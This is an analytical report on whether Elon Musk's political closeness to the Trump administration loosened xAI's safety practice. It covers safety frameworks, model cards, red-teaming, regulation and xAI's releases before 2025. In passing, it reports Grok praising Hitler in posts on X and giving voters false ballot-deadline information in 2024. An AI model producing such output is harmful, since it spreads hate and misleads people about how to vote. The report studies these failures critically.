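# xAI, political proximity and frontier AI safety practice

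## xAI, its owner's government role and the safety rules of the time

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. It makes Grok, a family of language, image and video models that most people meet as a chatbot inside X, the social network formerly known as Twitter. Musk also runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, and for the first months of 2025 he held a post in the administration of President Donald Trump. In that same year xAI published little about the safety of its models, and Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts on X. An obvious suspicion follows, that closeness to power spared the company demands which its competitors had to meet. There is also a duller reading, in which xAI went on working much as it had since 2023. Choosing between the two takes dates: when Musk stood in favour and when he did not, and which safety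 rules applied to xAI at each point.

### The company and its names

Musk set up xAI in Nevada as a public-benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The company had dropped that status by May 2024. Eleven researchers, several from established AI laboratories, founded it with him. xAI released the first Grok in November 2023. By the end of March 2026 all eleven researchers had left, leaving Musk as the only remaining founder.

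On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, which put Grok and the network it posts on under one holding company. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. The second deal matters more for xAI's relations with Washington because SpaceX, which launches satellites and crews for the Defense Department and NASA, now owns Grok's developer. In 2025 the two firms had little legal connection beyond a shared owner, so a threat against SpaceX's contracts affected xAI only through Musk.

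xAI was renamed first to match its owner and then to match the president's terminology. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, although Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's “super intelligence” demand* dates that name to the February purchase. On 22 September Trump announced at the United Nations that American documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and a week later he signed an order imposing the term on executive agencies, as Cybernews' *“Super intelligence” fan Elon Musk promises to rename SpaceXAI* (2026) reports. Musk announced on 4 October that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. Within ten days the company's X account and website carried the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, while the legal entity remained SpaceXAI LLC. The order bound only federal agencies,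 so Musk complied voluntarily. This report uses the older name, xAI, throughout.

### Musk and the Trump administration

Political proximity here means that an owner or company has access to the government of the day, holds office in it or is in its favour. Musk's has risen and fallen in four phases.

Musk had very little favour with the US government for most of xAI's early life. According to a Euronews timeline (2025), he had said that he voted for Democrats in 2016 and 2020, and in 2017 he resigned from two White House advisory councils when Trump left the Paris climate accord. He endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, minutes after the assassination attempt at a rally in Pennsylvania, when xAI was already sixteen months old. A month later, in a conversation broadcast on X, he proposed a commission on government efficiency with himself as a member. Axios' *How Trump and Musk went from bromance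 to bitter dispute* (2025) reports that he gave more than $250 million to a political action committee that backed Trump, which made him the campaign's largest donor. Joe Biden remained president until 20 January 2025, and Musk was spending heavily to keep Biden's party from another term, so xAI had no ally in the White House when it decided what to publish in 2023 and 2024.

After the election, Trump announced that Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, a former Republican presidential candidate, would lead a Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut federal spending and staff. MPR News (2025) reported that the two men proposed to Congress a 75 per cent cut in the federal workforce and $2 trillion in savings. Ramaswamy left before the inauguration. Musk served from 20 January to 30 May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Smiles With Donald and Tiffany Trump at Mar-a-Lago*. He was an unpaid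 senior adviser to the president and a "special government employee", a status for temporary staff with a limit of 130 days. Federal conflict-of-interest law bars such employees from taking part in official matters that affect their own finances. Musk nevertheless kept his companies. During these four months, xAI released Grok 3, circulated a first draft of its safety framework and bought X.

Musk and Trump fell out within a week of Musk's departure. The quarrel became public on 5 June, and *Musk-Trump relationship timeline* (Moore, 2025) described it the next day as a "bitter public feud". Musk called the president's tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination" and claimed, without evidence, that unreleased files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein named Trump. Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. After Trump signed the bill on 4 July, Musk announced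 a new political party, and Trump replied that Musk had gone "off the rails".

Two of the events that matter most for xAI happened during this quarrel. Grok's worst antisemitic posts date from 8 July 2025, more than five weeks after Musk left office, and the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million on 14 July. Musk's personal standing with Trump was then at its lowest, which is a problem for any account that uses it to explain the contract. The government may have needed Musk's companies whether or not the president liked him. Outlook India's *Trump-Musk Feud Ends in $100 Million Republican Midterm Alliance*, a second-hand account that draws on NDTV, describes a review of SpaceX's contracts after the quarrel, which found most of them critical to the Defense Department and NASA. But that finding concerned rockets, and the government had several other suppliers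 of chatbots.

The break between Trump and Musk ended gradually. Vice President JD Vance and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, contacted Musk the day after the worst exchange, according to Outlook India, and Musk telephoned Trump early the following week. Musk gave up his plan for a political party late that summer. In September 2025 the two men talked at the memorial service for the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. IBTimes UK's *Trump Warns Elon Musk That Those Who Stray From MAGA* treats this as the first public hint of a reconciliation, though Trump said that month that he was not ready to take Musk back into his inner circle. The two camps had also kept financial ties. 1789 Capital, the firm of Trump's eldest son, invested in xAI, SpaceX and the brain-implant company Neuralink, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump, Elon Musk Feud Explained*. In January 2026 the defence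 secretary, Pete Hegseth, thanked Musk by name when announcing that Grok would join the military's AI platform, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

In May 2026 Musk flew to Beijing on Air Force One. He was one of only two business executives Trump invited aboard, while fifteen others made their own way, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *Trump and Musk* (2026). The fund is an advocacy group that campaigns against what it regards as Musk's undue influence. Its figure of at least $10 billion in new contracts and grants since mid-2025 covers all his companies, so little can be inferred from it about xAI alone. The report also dates several events that autumn. Musk sat at the head table when Trump gave a state dinner for Xi Jinping in late September, and beside Trump at a lunch for technology executives on 29 September.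 The next day Hegseth named him a leader of Project Meridian, a 120-day Pentagon study of future warfare, together with Palmer Luckey of the arms maker Anduril and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Returns to Co-Lead Pentagon's Project Meridian on Future Warfare* calls this a return to a formal government role, though Hegseth said the project would write no new policy. Trump gave Musk a National Medal of Science on 8 October, according to thatnoisytrump.com's *What did Musk get from Trump?* (2026). This newsletter article cites Al Jazeera for the award, but it was produced with AI assistance and may not be reliable.

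Before the midterm elections, Musk pledged at least $100 million to the Republicans, and he spent about $446 million, according to a total repeated by IBTimes UK. The Democrats won control of Congress. On 18 November he told the New York Times that he was "not MAGA", the label for Trump's movement, and that he felt "pretty foolish" about the money. Trump replied the next day that Musk was still a friend (Scribner, 2026, *Trump backs Elon Musk in latest MAGA breakup*). Musk had been in China with Trump that week, and he was a guest at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, at Thanksgiving. At the end of November 2026, he remains close to the president but faces a hostile Congress from January. Two Arizona Democrats, Senator Ruben Gallego and Representative Yassamin Ansari, have already suggested that he could face investigation regardless of how he now describes his politics.

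Musk's formal office was a poor measure of his political favour. He held his most powerful post for little more than four months and had quarrelled with much of the Cabinet before leaving it. In 2026 he had a seat beside the president for months before he had any title.

### Frameworks, model cards, system prompts and red-teaming

Four objects recur in any argument about a developer's safety practice, and they do different work.

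A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it accepts, and what it does when a model exceeds that level. "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies then in existence. Under most of them, the developer names a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold for it. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for a model that could significantly help people with only basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The developer then tests its models against the threshold and must add protections as a model comes close. Some protections guard against theft of the model's weights, the numerical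 parameters needed to run a copy, and others stop users from extracting dangerous help. If the protections fall short, the developer promises to hold the model back. Companies largely choose for themselves how much to promise. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight.

A model card, or system card, is the report a developer issues with a particular model, describing its safety tests and their results. The card lets outsiders check whether the company kept its framework's standing commitments for that model, which would otherwise be hard to verify. If the company has no framework, the card still gives test results, but there is no stated limit to judge them against.

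Red-teaming is one source of those results. Testers inside or outside the company try to make a model misbehave before its public release. They may disguise a request for a nerve-agent recipe, or spend a long conversation coaxing a chatbot into being abusive. A good red team finds failures that a fixed questionnaire misses, but it cannot prove that none remain.

The system prompt is a set of plain-language instructions that the operator gives a chatbot before any user's message arrives. It might set a tone, forbid a topic or name sources that the chatbot should distrust. An operator can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, so a chatbot's public behaviour can change long after the company has finished the tests in its model card. For a product that posts straight to a social network, this is a gap in the usual safety procedure.

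### Who could demand what

At the start of 2025, the expectation that developers would publish these documents rested mainly on a promise made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework for severe risks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The deadline was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and xAI's draft framework appeared that month. Some press reports mistakenly place the draft at the Seoul summit, which took place nine months earlier.

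Nobody could enforce the Seoul commitments, which created no inspector or penalty and left each company to judge its own compliance. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty, but METR counted only twelve published policies in December 2025, so at least eight signatories had produced nothing that met METR's description. A company that fell short risked embarrassment from journalists, researchers, watchdog groups and its own staff, but it ran no legal risk, even if it had no allies in Washington. A friendly administration could therefore help such a company only by keeping quiet.

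AI companies did have federal duties for a time. Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. It required companies to report to the Commerce Department when they trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that only the very largest projects reach. They also had to tell the government, in confidence, how they protected the model's weights and what their red-teaming found. The order did not require companies to publish a framework or a model card, and it set no safety standard that a model had to pass before release.

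Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day Musk's term in office began. The timing is weak evidence of favour, because the revocation lifted the reporting duties from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta as well as xAI, and three of those four had far more models to report on. The Republican platform released on 8 July 2024, five days before Musk endorsed Trump, had already promised to repeal the order. The revocation also cannot explain a missing public document, since the order never required one. It did leave every American developer without a federal frontier-safety rule, and no state had one in force at any point during Musk's time at DOGE. It is therefore hard to say which legal demand his position could have protected xAI from in those months. If it did protect xAI, it did so against softer pressures, or against general laws on consumer protection and online content.

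Binding rules arrived after Musk had left the government, and they came from governments that Trump does not control. The European Union's AI Act placed duties on providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The EU Code of Practice, published that July, is a voluntary way to comply. Providers that sign and follow it can use it to show that they meet the Act, while others must show this by other means. For the most capable models, the Code requires providers to define tiers of systemic risk. Under the conditions METR quotes, the tiers must be based on what a model can do, be measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. The European Commission enforces the Act's duties on general-purpose models, but it could not fine xAI or any other provider until 2 August 2026,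 a year after those duties began. Fines are capped at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California went further on publication. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models above the same 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue of more than $500 million. xAI's reported revenue for 2025 was $3.2 billion. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted by METR. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state and issue a transparency report with each new frontier model, which makes the model card a legal requirement. The duty to comply is the main change from the Seoul commitments. A developer can still write a framework that promises little, but if it breaks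 that framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for a company of xAI's size, so the public record of a violation matters more than the fine. xAI dated the successor to its first framework 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but success in court would have eased the rules for every large developer, much as his revocation of Biden's AI order had in January.

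All these instruments deal with catastrophe, which limits their relevance to Grok. SB 53 defines its central risk as an incident that contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The European Code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, and the Seoul commitments on severe risks in general. A chatbot that praises Hitler to millions of readers may point to careless testing, and a good red team ought to catch it, but that alone would probably not have broken any of these rules, even if all of them had been in force in July 2025.

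## Two explanations and what each predicts

According to the insulation explanation, political proximity loosened xAI's safety practice by sparing the company consequences or demands it would otherwise have faced. According to the continuity explanation, xAI's practice after January 2025 continued habits and aims already visible in 2023 and 2024.

### The two arguments

The insulation explanation needs four premises:

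1. Musk stood close enough to the administration that officials hesitated to act against his companies, or were willing to act for them.
2. xAI therefore escaped some penalty, inquiry or demand that a company with an ordinary owner would have met.
3. The people who ran xAI knew this, or at least expected it.
4. Because they expected it, they tested less, published less or released models sooner than they otherwise would have.

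Premises 1 and 2 amount to the claim that the government treated xAI leniently, and premises 3 and 4 to the claim that this leniency changed what xAI did. People often argue for the second claim with evidence for the first, but an agency can drop a case against a company that would have behaved the same way with the case open. An owner may also cut back on precautions because he expects protection that no official gave him.

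The continuity explanation has three premises:

1. xAI settled how much it tested, what it published and how freely Grok could speak in 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office.
2. Musk had the final say throughout and wanted much the same things from Grok.
3. Practice after January 2025 differed from the earlier practice no more than bigger models and a larger audience would lead one to expect.

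If all three premises hold, political closeness adds little to the explanation. The second is more likely to hold for Musk than for his staff, because his co-founders have all left. A habit that continued after they left must have been Musk's or part of the company's routines. The government may still have been lenient, but on this argument its leniency made no difference to the company's conduct.

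The two explanations overlap. Suppose xAI's habits dated from 2023, and pressure from customers, journalists and regulators would have ended them in 2025 if someone else had owned the company. Practice would look unchanged, but political proximity would have kept it that way. Unchanged practice is therefore weaker evidence for continuity than it seems, unless developers without a politically connected owner also failed to improve.

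### Four routes from closeness to practice

The simplest route is for an agency never to begin enforcement. Agencies have more possible cases than their staff can pursue, so an official who fears for a budget or a promotion can pick another target without any order from above. This leaves almost no trace, but cancelled cases are easier to count. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that opposes Trump, follows more than 540 federal cases against over 450 corporations in its *Tracker*. The administration cancelled 162 of them and halted 14 in its first year. Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026) reports the group's estimate that at least 18 corporations avoided $3.1 billion in penalties as a result.

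Those totals are clearer evidence of a retreat from enforcement than of favouritism. Public Citizen's *Canceled Corporate Enforcement* (2026) found ties to the administration at 55 of the corporations that benefited, one third of the total. The ties included donating to Trump's inauguration or his White House ballroom and employing former insiders. The other two thirds got the same relief, though the group listed no such ties for them. To show that ties helped, one would also need to know how common they were among corporations whose cases went ahead.

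Public Citizen's *Deleting Tech Enforcement* names xAI and Musk's other companies among technology firms in a position to exploit their ties, but it also names Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. During the quarrel between Musk and Trump, Public Citizen saw only "uncertainty" about the cases against Musk's businesses, according to Gizmodo. Even a halted case gives limited comfort, since Axios' *Dozens of companies get a pass from Trump administration, study finds* (2025) points out that the government can restart it.

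Federal contracts are a second route. When a scandal drives away customers and investors, a contract can replace some of the lost money and reassure other buyers, without any agency having to overlook a violation. The contract has to be large enough to make a financial difference, however, and the Defense Department's contract of July 2025 could have brought xAI at most about 6 per cent of its reported revenue for that year. Its value as an endorsement may have been greater. A government customer can also push a supplier towards better practice by demanding tests before it buys.

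The federal government can also help a company against regulators outside its control, by threatening a foreign government with tariffs or by suing a state, as Trump's order against state AI laws envisaged. Such help supports the insulation explanation only if xAI received more of it than its competitors did, or received it because of Musk.

The last route depends on the owner's expectations and requires no act by any official. If Musk believed that no penalty would follow, he had less reason to pay for tests or delay a release. The other three routes produce leniency, which loosens safety practice mainly by strengthening this belief. The last route is also the hardest to observe. The best evidence would be internal messages, testimony from people who were present when decisions were made, or decisions that changed soon after his political standing did.

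### Connected firms in other industries

Economists have studied the same two claims in industries that have inspectors and where harm is easy to count. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) covers 1,332 worker deaths between 2008 and 2013 at publicly traded Chinese companies in mining, chemicals, metals, construction and related industries. Fisman and Wang counted a firm as connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor, a vice-mayor or an official of at least equal rank. Connected firms had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at the others.

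Connected firms were also larger and more often state-owned, which might account for some of that gap. Fisman and Wang therefore compared the same firms in years with and without a connected executive. The death rate was still more than twice as high in the connected years. This comparison is the closest to xAI's situation, because xAI also moved in and out of favour.

The protection seems to have worked before accidents and failed after them. Among firms whose status changed during the period, in years without a death, the press reported a major safety violation in 4.6 per cent of unconnected firm-years and in none of the connected ones. The numbers are small, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. In years with a death, the rates were almost identical, at 16 and 15.8 per cent. Investors seem to have understood this, because connected firms lost over 8 per cent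 of their market value relative to unconnected firms in the thirty trading days after a fatal accident.

Fisman and Wang explain the pattern with a model of an inspector's choice. Let *p* be the chance that a firm which skimps on safety has a fatal accident in a given period, *D* the damage that a death does to the inspector's career, and *a* what the inspector loses by auditing the firm, which is greater when the firm has powerful friends. Over two periods the chance of a death is *p*(2 − *p*), because a first death brings scrutiny that stops the skimping. Even an inspector who is certain that the firm is skimping will not audit it if *a* is greater than *p*(2 − *p*)*D*. If *p* is 10 per cent, that threshold is 19 per cent of *D*.

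Under the model, a rise in *D* should matter most at connected firms. Several Chinese provinces raised *D* by making officials' promotion depend on safety targets. Death rates then fell by 86 per cent at connected firms and by 30 per cent at other firms. Fisman and Wang warn that neither connections nor the new laws were random, so the causal reading remains tentative. Still, the findings support both parts of the insulation argument, since inspectors seem to have been lenient with connected firms and those firms seem to have been more dangerous.

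An American study of air pollution supports only the first half. Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, compared companies that had donated to narrow winners and narrow losers in congressional elections between 1980 and 2010 decided by less than five percentage points. Luck plays a large part in such close races, so the two groups should be similar. The Environmental Protection Agency investigated both equally often, but companies that had backed more winners received fewer and smaller penalties. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of a company's candidates who won was associated with a reduction of about 4.4 per cent in total fines. Penalties rose again when a politician the company had backed lost office.

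Yet Heitz and colleagues found no clear difference in emissions. They used readings from air monitors within two miles of the companies' plants. Of seven pollutants, only carbon monoxide was higher near connected plants, and that difference was only weakly statistically significant. Outdoor monitors also pick up pollution from other sources, which could have masked a modest increase. On this evidence, connected companies polluted about as much as the others but paid less in penalties.

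The findings for mining are worse. *Mining for Favors* (Shcherbakova, 2021), a working paper, compared American mining companies that lobbied on mine safety with those that did not. Companies in trouble have more reason to lobby, so she needed something that changed lobbying without directly changing safety, and used whether a politician from the company's state sat on a congressional committee that oversees workplace safety. She estimated that lobbying cut a company's costs for breaking the rules by about 30 per cent, or $26,700 a quarter, and raised its death rate by 40 per cent. But a seat on the committee raised the chance of lobbying by only two percentage points, from an average of 14.5 per cent, which is a small effect on which to base such large estimates.

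Research is divided on whether political connections protect firms from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the accounts of listed companies. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that firms with long-standing ties through donations and lobbying faced fewer enforcement actions and lower penalties. In a sample of large frauds, Yu and Yu found that firms that lobbied escaped detection for 117 days longer and that regulators were 38 per cent less likely to catch them. But *Is the SEC captured?* (Heese, Khan and Ramanna, 2017) found that connected firms received more of the letters in which SEC staff question a company's filings, and that more senior staff took part in those reviews. In *Do Political Connections Induce More or Less Opportunistic Financial Reporting?*, Jennings, Kartapanis and Yu (2021) found more honest reporting after firms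 gained connections to politicians with influence over the SEC, and attributed it to closer scrutiny. Preuss and Koenigsgruber (2019) reviewed this literature in *How do corporate political connections influence financial reporting?* and judged it inconclusive.

The American results fit together better if agencies examine connected firms at least as often as others but punish them less. Shcherbakova found the largest benefit near the end of the process, in appeals before supposedly independent judges. Among the exceptions, Wiedemann (2022) estimates that connections to state attorneys general cut a company's chance of being investigated by three to six percentage points, though not every version of the estimate is statistically significant. For xAI, the size of a settlement or the quiet closure of an inquiry may therefore be more informative than whether an agency opened one.

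It is doubtful how far these findings apply to xAI. All the studies measure relief from rules that already existed. In early 2025, no federal agency had a duty to audit a developer's frontier safety tests, so Musk's friends had no inspector to discourage. Even in the studies with the worst results, an average across many firms does not show what happened at any one of them.

Musk also had a different kind of tie to the government. A White House position is worth more than a donation to a member of Congress, which suggests a larger effect, but it also attracts more attention. In *Power, Scrutiny, and Congressmen's Favoritism for Friends' Firms*, Do, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied candidates in close congressional races and companies whose directors had been their classmates. They found that winning a more powerful office could reduce favours to those companies, because the politician had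 more to lose from exposure. Officials may have been more careful about helping xAI while reporters were following Musk closely at DOGE than they were a year later.

The Chinese evidence also suggests that protection weakens once harm is public. If that holds for AI, xAI should have been least protected just after Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, and lenient treatment then would be stronger evidence of favour than the lack of action before the posts.

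### Rival causes

Four other causes could have produced the same behaviour. One is that safety practice may have loosened across the industry as governments lost interest in regulation and competition grew. In that case, xAI's competitors should have loosened their practices at about the same time, even though their owners held no office.

xAI also had a commercial reason to hurry. Musk founded it after ChatGPT had already made OpenAI famous, and a latecomer gains more than a leader from releasing a model a month early. Pressure of this kind should show most around major launches, whatever Musk's standing in Washington.

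Musk's beliefs about censorship are harder to separate from his politics. An owner who regards most limits on speech as censorship will want a less restrained chatbot under any president. The same beliefs may have drawn him towards Trump, in which case political closeness and loose safety practice would rise together without either causing the other. These beliefs could explain a system prompt that tells Grok to be provocative, but they wouldn't explain skipping tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, or releasing a model without a model card.

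Binding law, the fourth cause, usually pushes towards tighter safety practice, but it can hide a loosening elsewhere. Its effects should appear near legal deadlines and cover roughly what the law demands. A company that publishes a required framework in the week before a deadline has shown that it responds to law, but it may still have cut back on testing that no law requires.

### Predictions for each phase

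Musk's political standing changed direction several times in two years, so the two explanations predict different things. If political closeness drives safety practice, xAI should have become less careful while he was in office, more careful after his break with Trump, and less careful again after they reconciled. If habit drives it, xAI's practice should not have changed with his standing.

| Phase | If closeness drives practice | If habit drives practice | Other pressures at the time |
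|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025: little favour | More careful than in the months that followed | Sparse testing and publication already in place | Seoul commitments; Biden's reporting duties |
| January to May 2025: in office | Fewer tests, thinner or later documents | Much as in 2024 | Paris summit deadline; end of Biden's reporting duties |
| June to late summer 2025: the break | Tighter practice as protection becomes doubtful | No change that follows the quarrel | EU duties from August |
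| From autumn 2025: return to favour | Looser practice again | No change that follows the reconciliation | SB 53 from January 2026; EU fines from August 2026 |

Some phases test the insulation explanation better than others. During the break, insulation and European law both predict tighter practice, so the full version of xAI's Risk Management Framework, dated 20 August 2025, fits either. The first draft appeared while Musk was in office, but this is weak evidence against insulation because the Seoul deadline fell in the same month. The return to favour is more informative, because the law then pushed towards more disclosure while closeness should have allowed less. If xAI published more in 2026, the law probably outweighed favour, at least for published documents. If xAI neglected what the law required and nobody enforced it, the case for insulation would be stronger.

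A company that loses a political connection may also look for protection elsewhere. Islam, Rahman and Vansteenkiste (2023), in *Buying Local Favor?*, found that American firms gave more to charity when close elections weakened their local political ties and less when they strengthened them, using donations as insurance against the cost of breaking rules. A published safety framework could serve a similar purpose. If so, better documents after the break would show that xAI felt exposed, but not that it tested its models more carefully.

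Each phase happened only once, to one company, and the break with Trump lasted only a few months, so a single bad release can make xAI look careless for a whole phase. Counts of harmful outputs are especially unreliable. Grok's audience grew and more journalists were watching it, so reported failures could rise even if xAI's safety practices didn't change. Decisions about testing and publication are better evidence, though there are far fewer of them.

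The two explanations are hard to test mainly because a political change may affect xAI's practice only after a delay. Grok's worst posts came after Musk had left office. An opponent of the insulation explanation can cite that timing as evidence against it, while a supporter can blame choices xAI made when he was still there. If each side is free to choose the length of the delay, almost any sequence of events will fit both explanations. Musk's expectations make the timing even less clear, since he could plan for a friendly administration from election night in November 2024 and could hope for a reconciliation during the quarrel.

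The delay should depend on the kind of decision. Changes to Grok's system prompt can be made quickly, so they should closely track Musk's standing if political proximity matters. The decision to publish or withhold a model card is made in the weeks around the release. Hiring a safety team or changing how a model is trained takes months, so a choice made in one phase could take effect in the next.

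## xAI's safety record before 2025

The continuity explanation depends on what xAI did before Trump returned to office in January 2025, but the earlier part of that period is a better baseline. A careless release in November 2023 is better evidence of habit than one in December 2024, because by then Trump had won the election and Musk could expect favours.

### Musk's two ideas of dangerous AI

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk had founded xAI earlier that month. The company had no model to pause, and a pause would have given it time to catch up, so he gave up nothing by signing. He may still have been sincere. When he presented xAI to the public in July, he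 said a pause was no longer realistic but promised to build AI more responsibly, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s AI startup xAI unveils Grok, its first generative AI chatbot*.

Musk's support for SB 1047 is better evidence of concern, because the bill would have applied to xAI too once the company trained a large enough model. The 2024 California bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk wrote on X in late August that California should probably pass it. He had endorsed Trump six weeks earlier, so the alliance had not yet changed what he said in public about regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

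Musk also thought that political correctness in AI was a danger. In April 2023 he complained to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct, and he proposed a "TruthGPT" instead. In July he called a politically correct AI "incredibly dangerous" and gave the example of HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. His reasoning seems to be that a model that must avoid offensive truths learns to say false things, that having learned to deceive people about politics it may deceive them about other matters, and that a powerful system that deceives people could end up killing them. xAI would therefore build a "maximally truth-seeking" AI.

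The second step is reasonable, and many safety researchers share the worry about deceptive models. The first is much weaker. Much of safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, and a chatbot that refuses to write a recipe for nerve gas isn't lying. A developer that treats every refusal as dishonesty will remove protections unrelated to truthfulness. We can't tell from Musk's words alone whether xAI went that far.

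### Five releases

xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) introduced the first model, Grok-1, on 3 November 2023. It promised users a "rebellious streak" and answers to "spicy questions" that most other chatbots rejected. xAI had tested the model on school mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and had marked by hand its answers to a Hungarian school-leaving examination in mathematics, which it passed with 59 per cent. The company reported no test of how Grok handled harmful requests. It did list robustness against adversarial inputs among its research interests, and it said that it would work towards safeguards against catastrophic misuse. So the safeguards were a plan, while the chatbot was already going out to a limited number of users.

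xAI did publish a model card for Grok-1. The company plainly knew what a model card was, and it chose to write a very short one, with five brief entries. The card's only reference to safety testing is half a sentence about early testers, whose work on a version of the model included "adversarial testing". xAI did not disclose how many people took part, what they tried or what they found. OpenAI had issued a system card of about sixty pages with GPT-4 eight months earlier.

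The early Grok was tamer than its advertising. Before the launch, Musk posted an exchange in which a user asked for a cocaine recipe. OODA Loop's *Elon Musk debuts ‘Grok’ AI bot to rival ChatGPT, others* quotes the opening of the answer, in which Grok sarcastically pretends to fetch the recipe because it was "totally going to help". This reads as a joking refusal, though some later accounts describe the answer as detailed instructions. When X's higher-paying subscribers got access in December, some found that Grok gave progressive answers to political questions. Musk blamed text on the internet and promised to move Grok closer to neutrality. He was already intervening in the chatbot's politics thirteen months before Trump took office.

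On 17 March 2024 xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* announced that the model's 314 billion parameters were available online under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. Asif, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, described it as the largest language model yet made public and the code that came with it as "barebones". xAI had released the base model, which had not been through the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during that training, so this version had probably never learned to. The early testers had tried a version of Grok-1 before its launch as a chatbot, but their unpublished results would not have covered the base model. xAI issued no safety documentation for the base model and, unlike with a chatbot, could not withdraw it once people had downloaded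 the parameters.

This release can fairly be defended, because Grok-1 was well behind GPT-4 and Meta had already published base models. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, estimated that running it would take about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory, which put it out of reach of most amateurs. Open weights also let outsiders run whatever tests they like, a kind of transparency that OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer for their best models. But the openness was limited, since Willison found very little information about the training data.

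Less than two weeks later, xAI announced Grok-1.5, which scored higher in mathematics and programming and could take in sixteen times as much text at once. The announcement covered benchmarks and computing infrastructure but contained nothing about safety.

Grok-2 followed on 13 August 2024. xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024) placed it ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on a public leaderboard where people vote between two chatbots' answers. xAI's own staff, whom it calls AI Tutors, also compared pairs of answers, and the company focused on whether Grok followed instructions and got its facts right. Accuracy contributes modestly to safety, but following instructions can work against it, since a person with bad intentions also wants a model that does so. xAI reported no tests for dangerous knowledge or abusive output, and it described security features only for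 protecting business customers' accounts. OpenAI had published the system card for GPT-4o five days earlier, although that was three months after the model's release.

xAI's last release of the year was Aurora, its own image model. Aurora appeared in Grok's menu on 7 December, disappeared the next day and returned officially on 9 December. Engadget's *Grok’s new ‘Aurora’ image generator is back, and rolling out to everyone* suggests that the first appearance may have been premature, and Musk told a user that the system was still in beta. In *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024), xAI praised Aurora's realistic portraits of people and promised that users would soon be able to edit uploaded pictures. The company described no safeguards for either. It had also just opened Grok to non-paying users, so any mistake would reach many more people.

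### Ballot deadlines and pictures of politicians

After President Biden withdrew from the election on 21 July 2024, Grok falsely told users that the deadline for changing the ballot had passed in nine states, which would have kept a new Democratic candidate off the ballot there. Only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, but screenshots of the answer spread across social networks. On 5 August the secretaries of state of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington, who oversee elections there, complained in an open letter to Musk that Grok had repeated the error for more than a week, until 31 July. They asked him to direct election questions to a nonpartisan voting site. Later that month xAI changed Grok to refer users to Vote.gov, a federal site, before answering election questions.

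The error happened to suit Trump, whom Musk had endorsed eight days before Biden withdrew, but nothing suggests that anyone at xAI planned it, and chatbots often get dates and rules wrong. The correction is more useful evidence, because within a month xAI did roughly what five state officials had asked, even though they had no authority over Grok's answers and four of them were Democrats, whose party Musk was campaigning against. Pressure from officials could therefore change the product in 2024, at least when the request was easy to meet and the mistake was beyond dispute.

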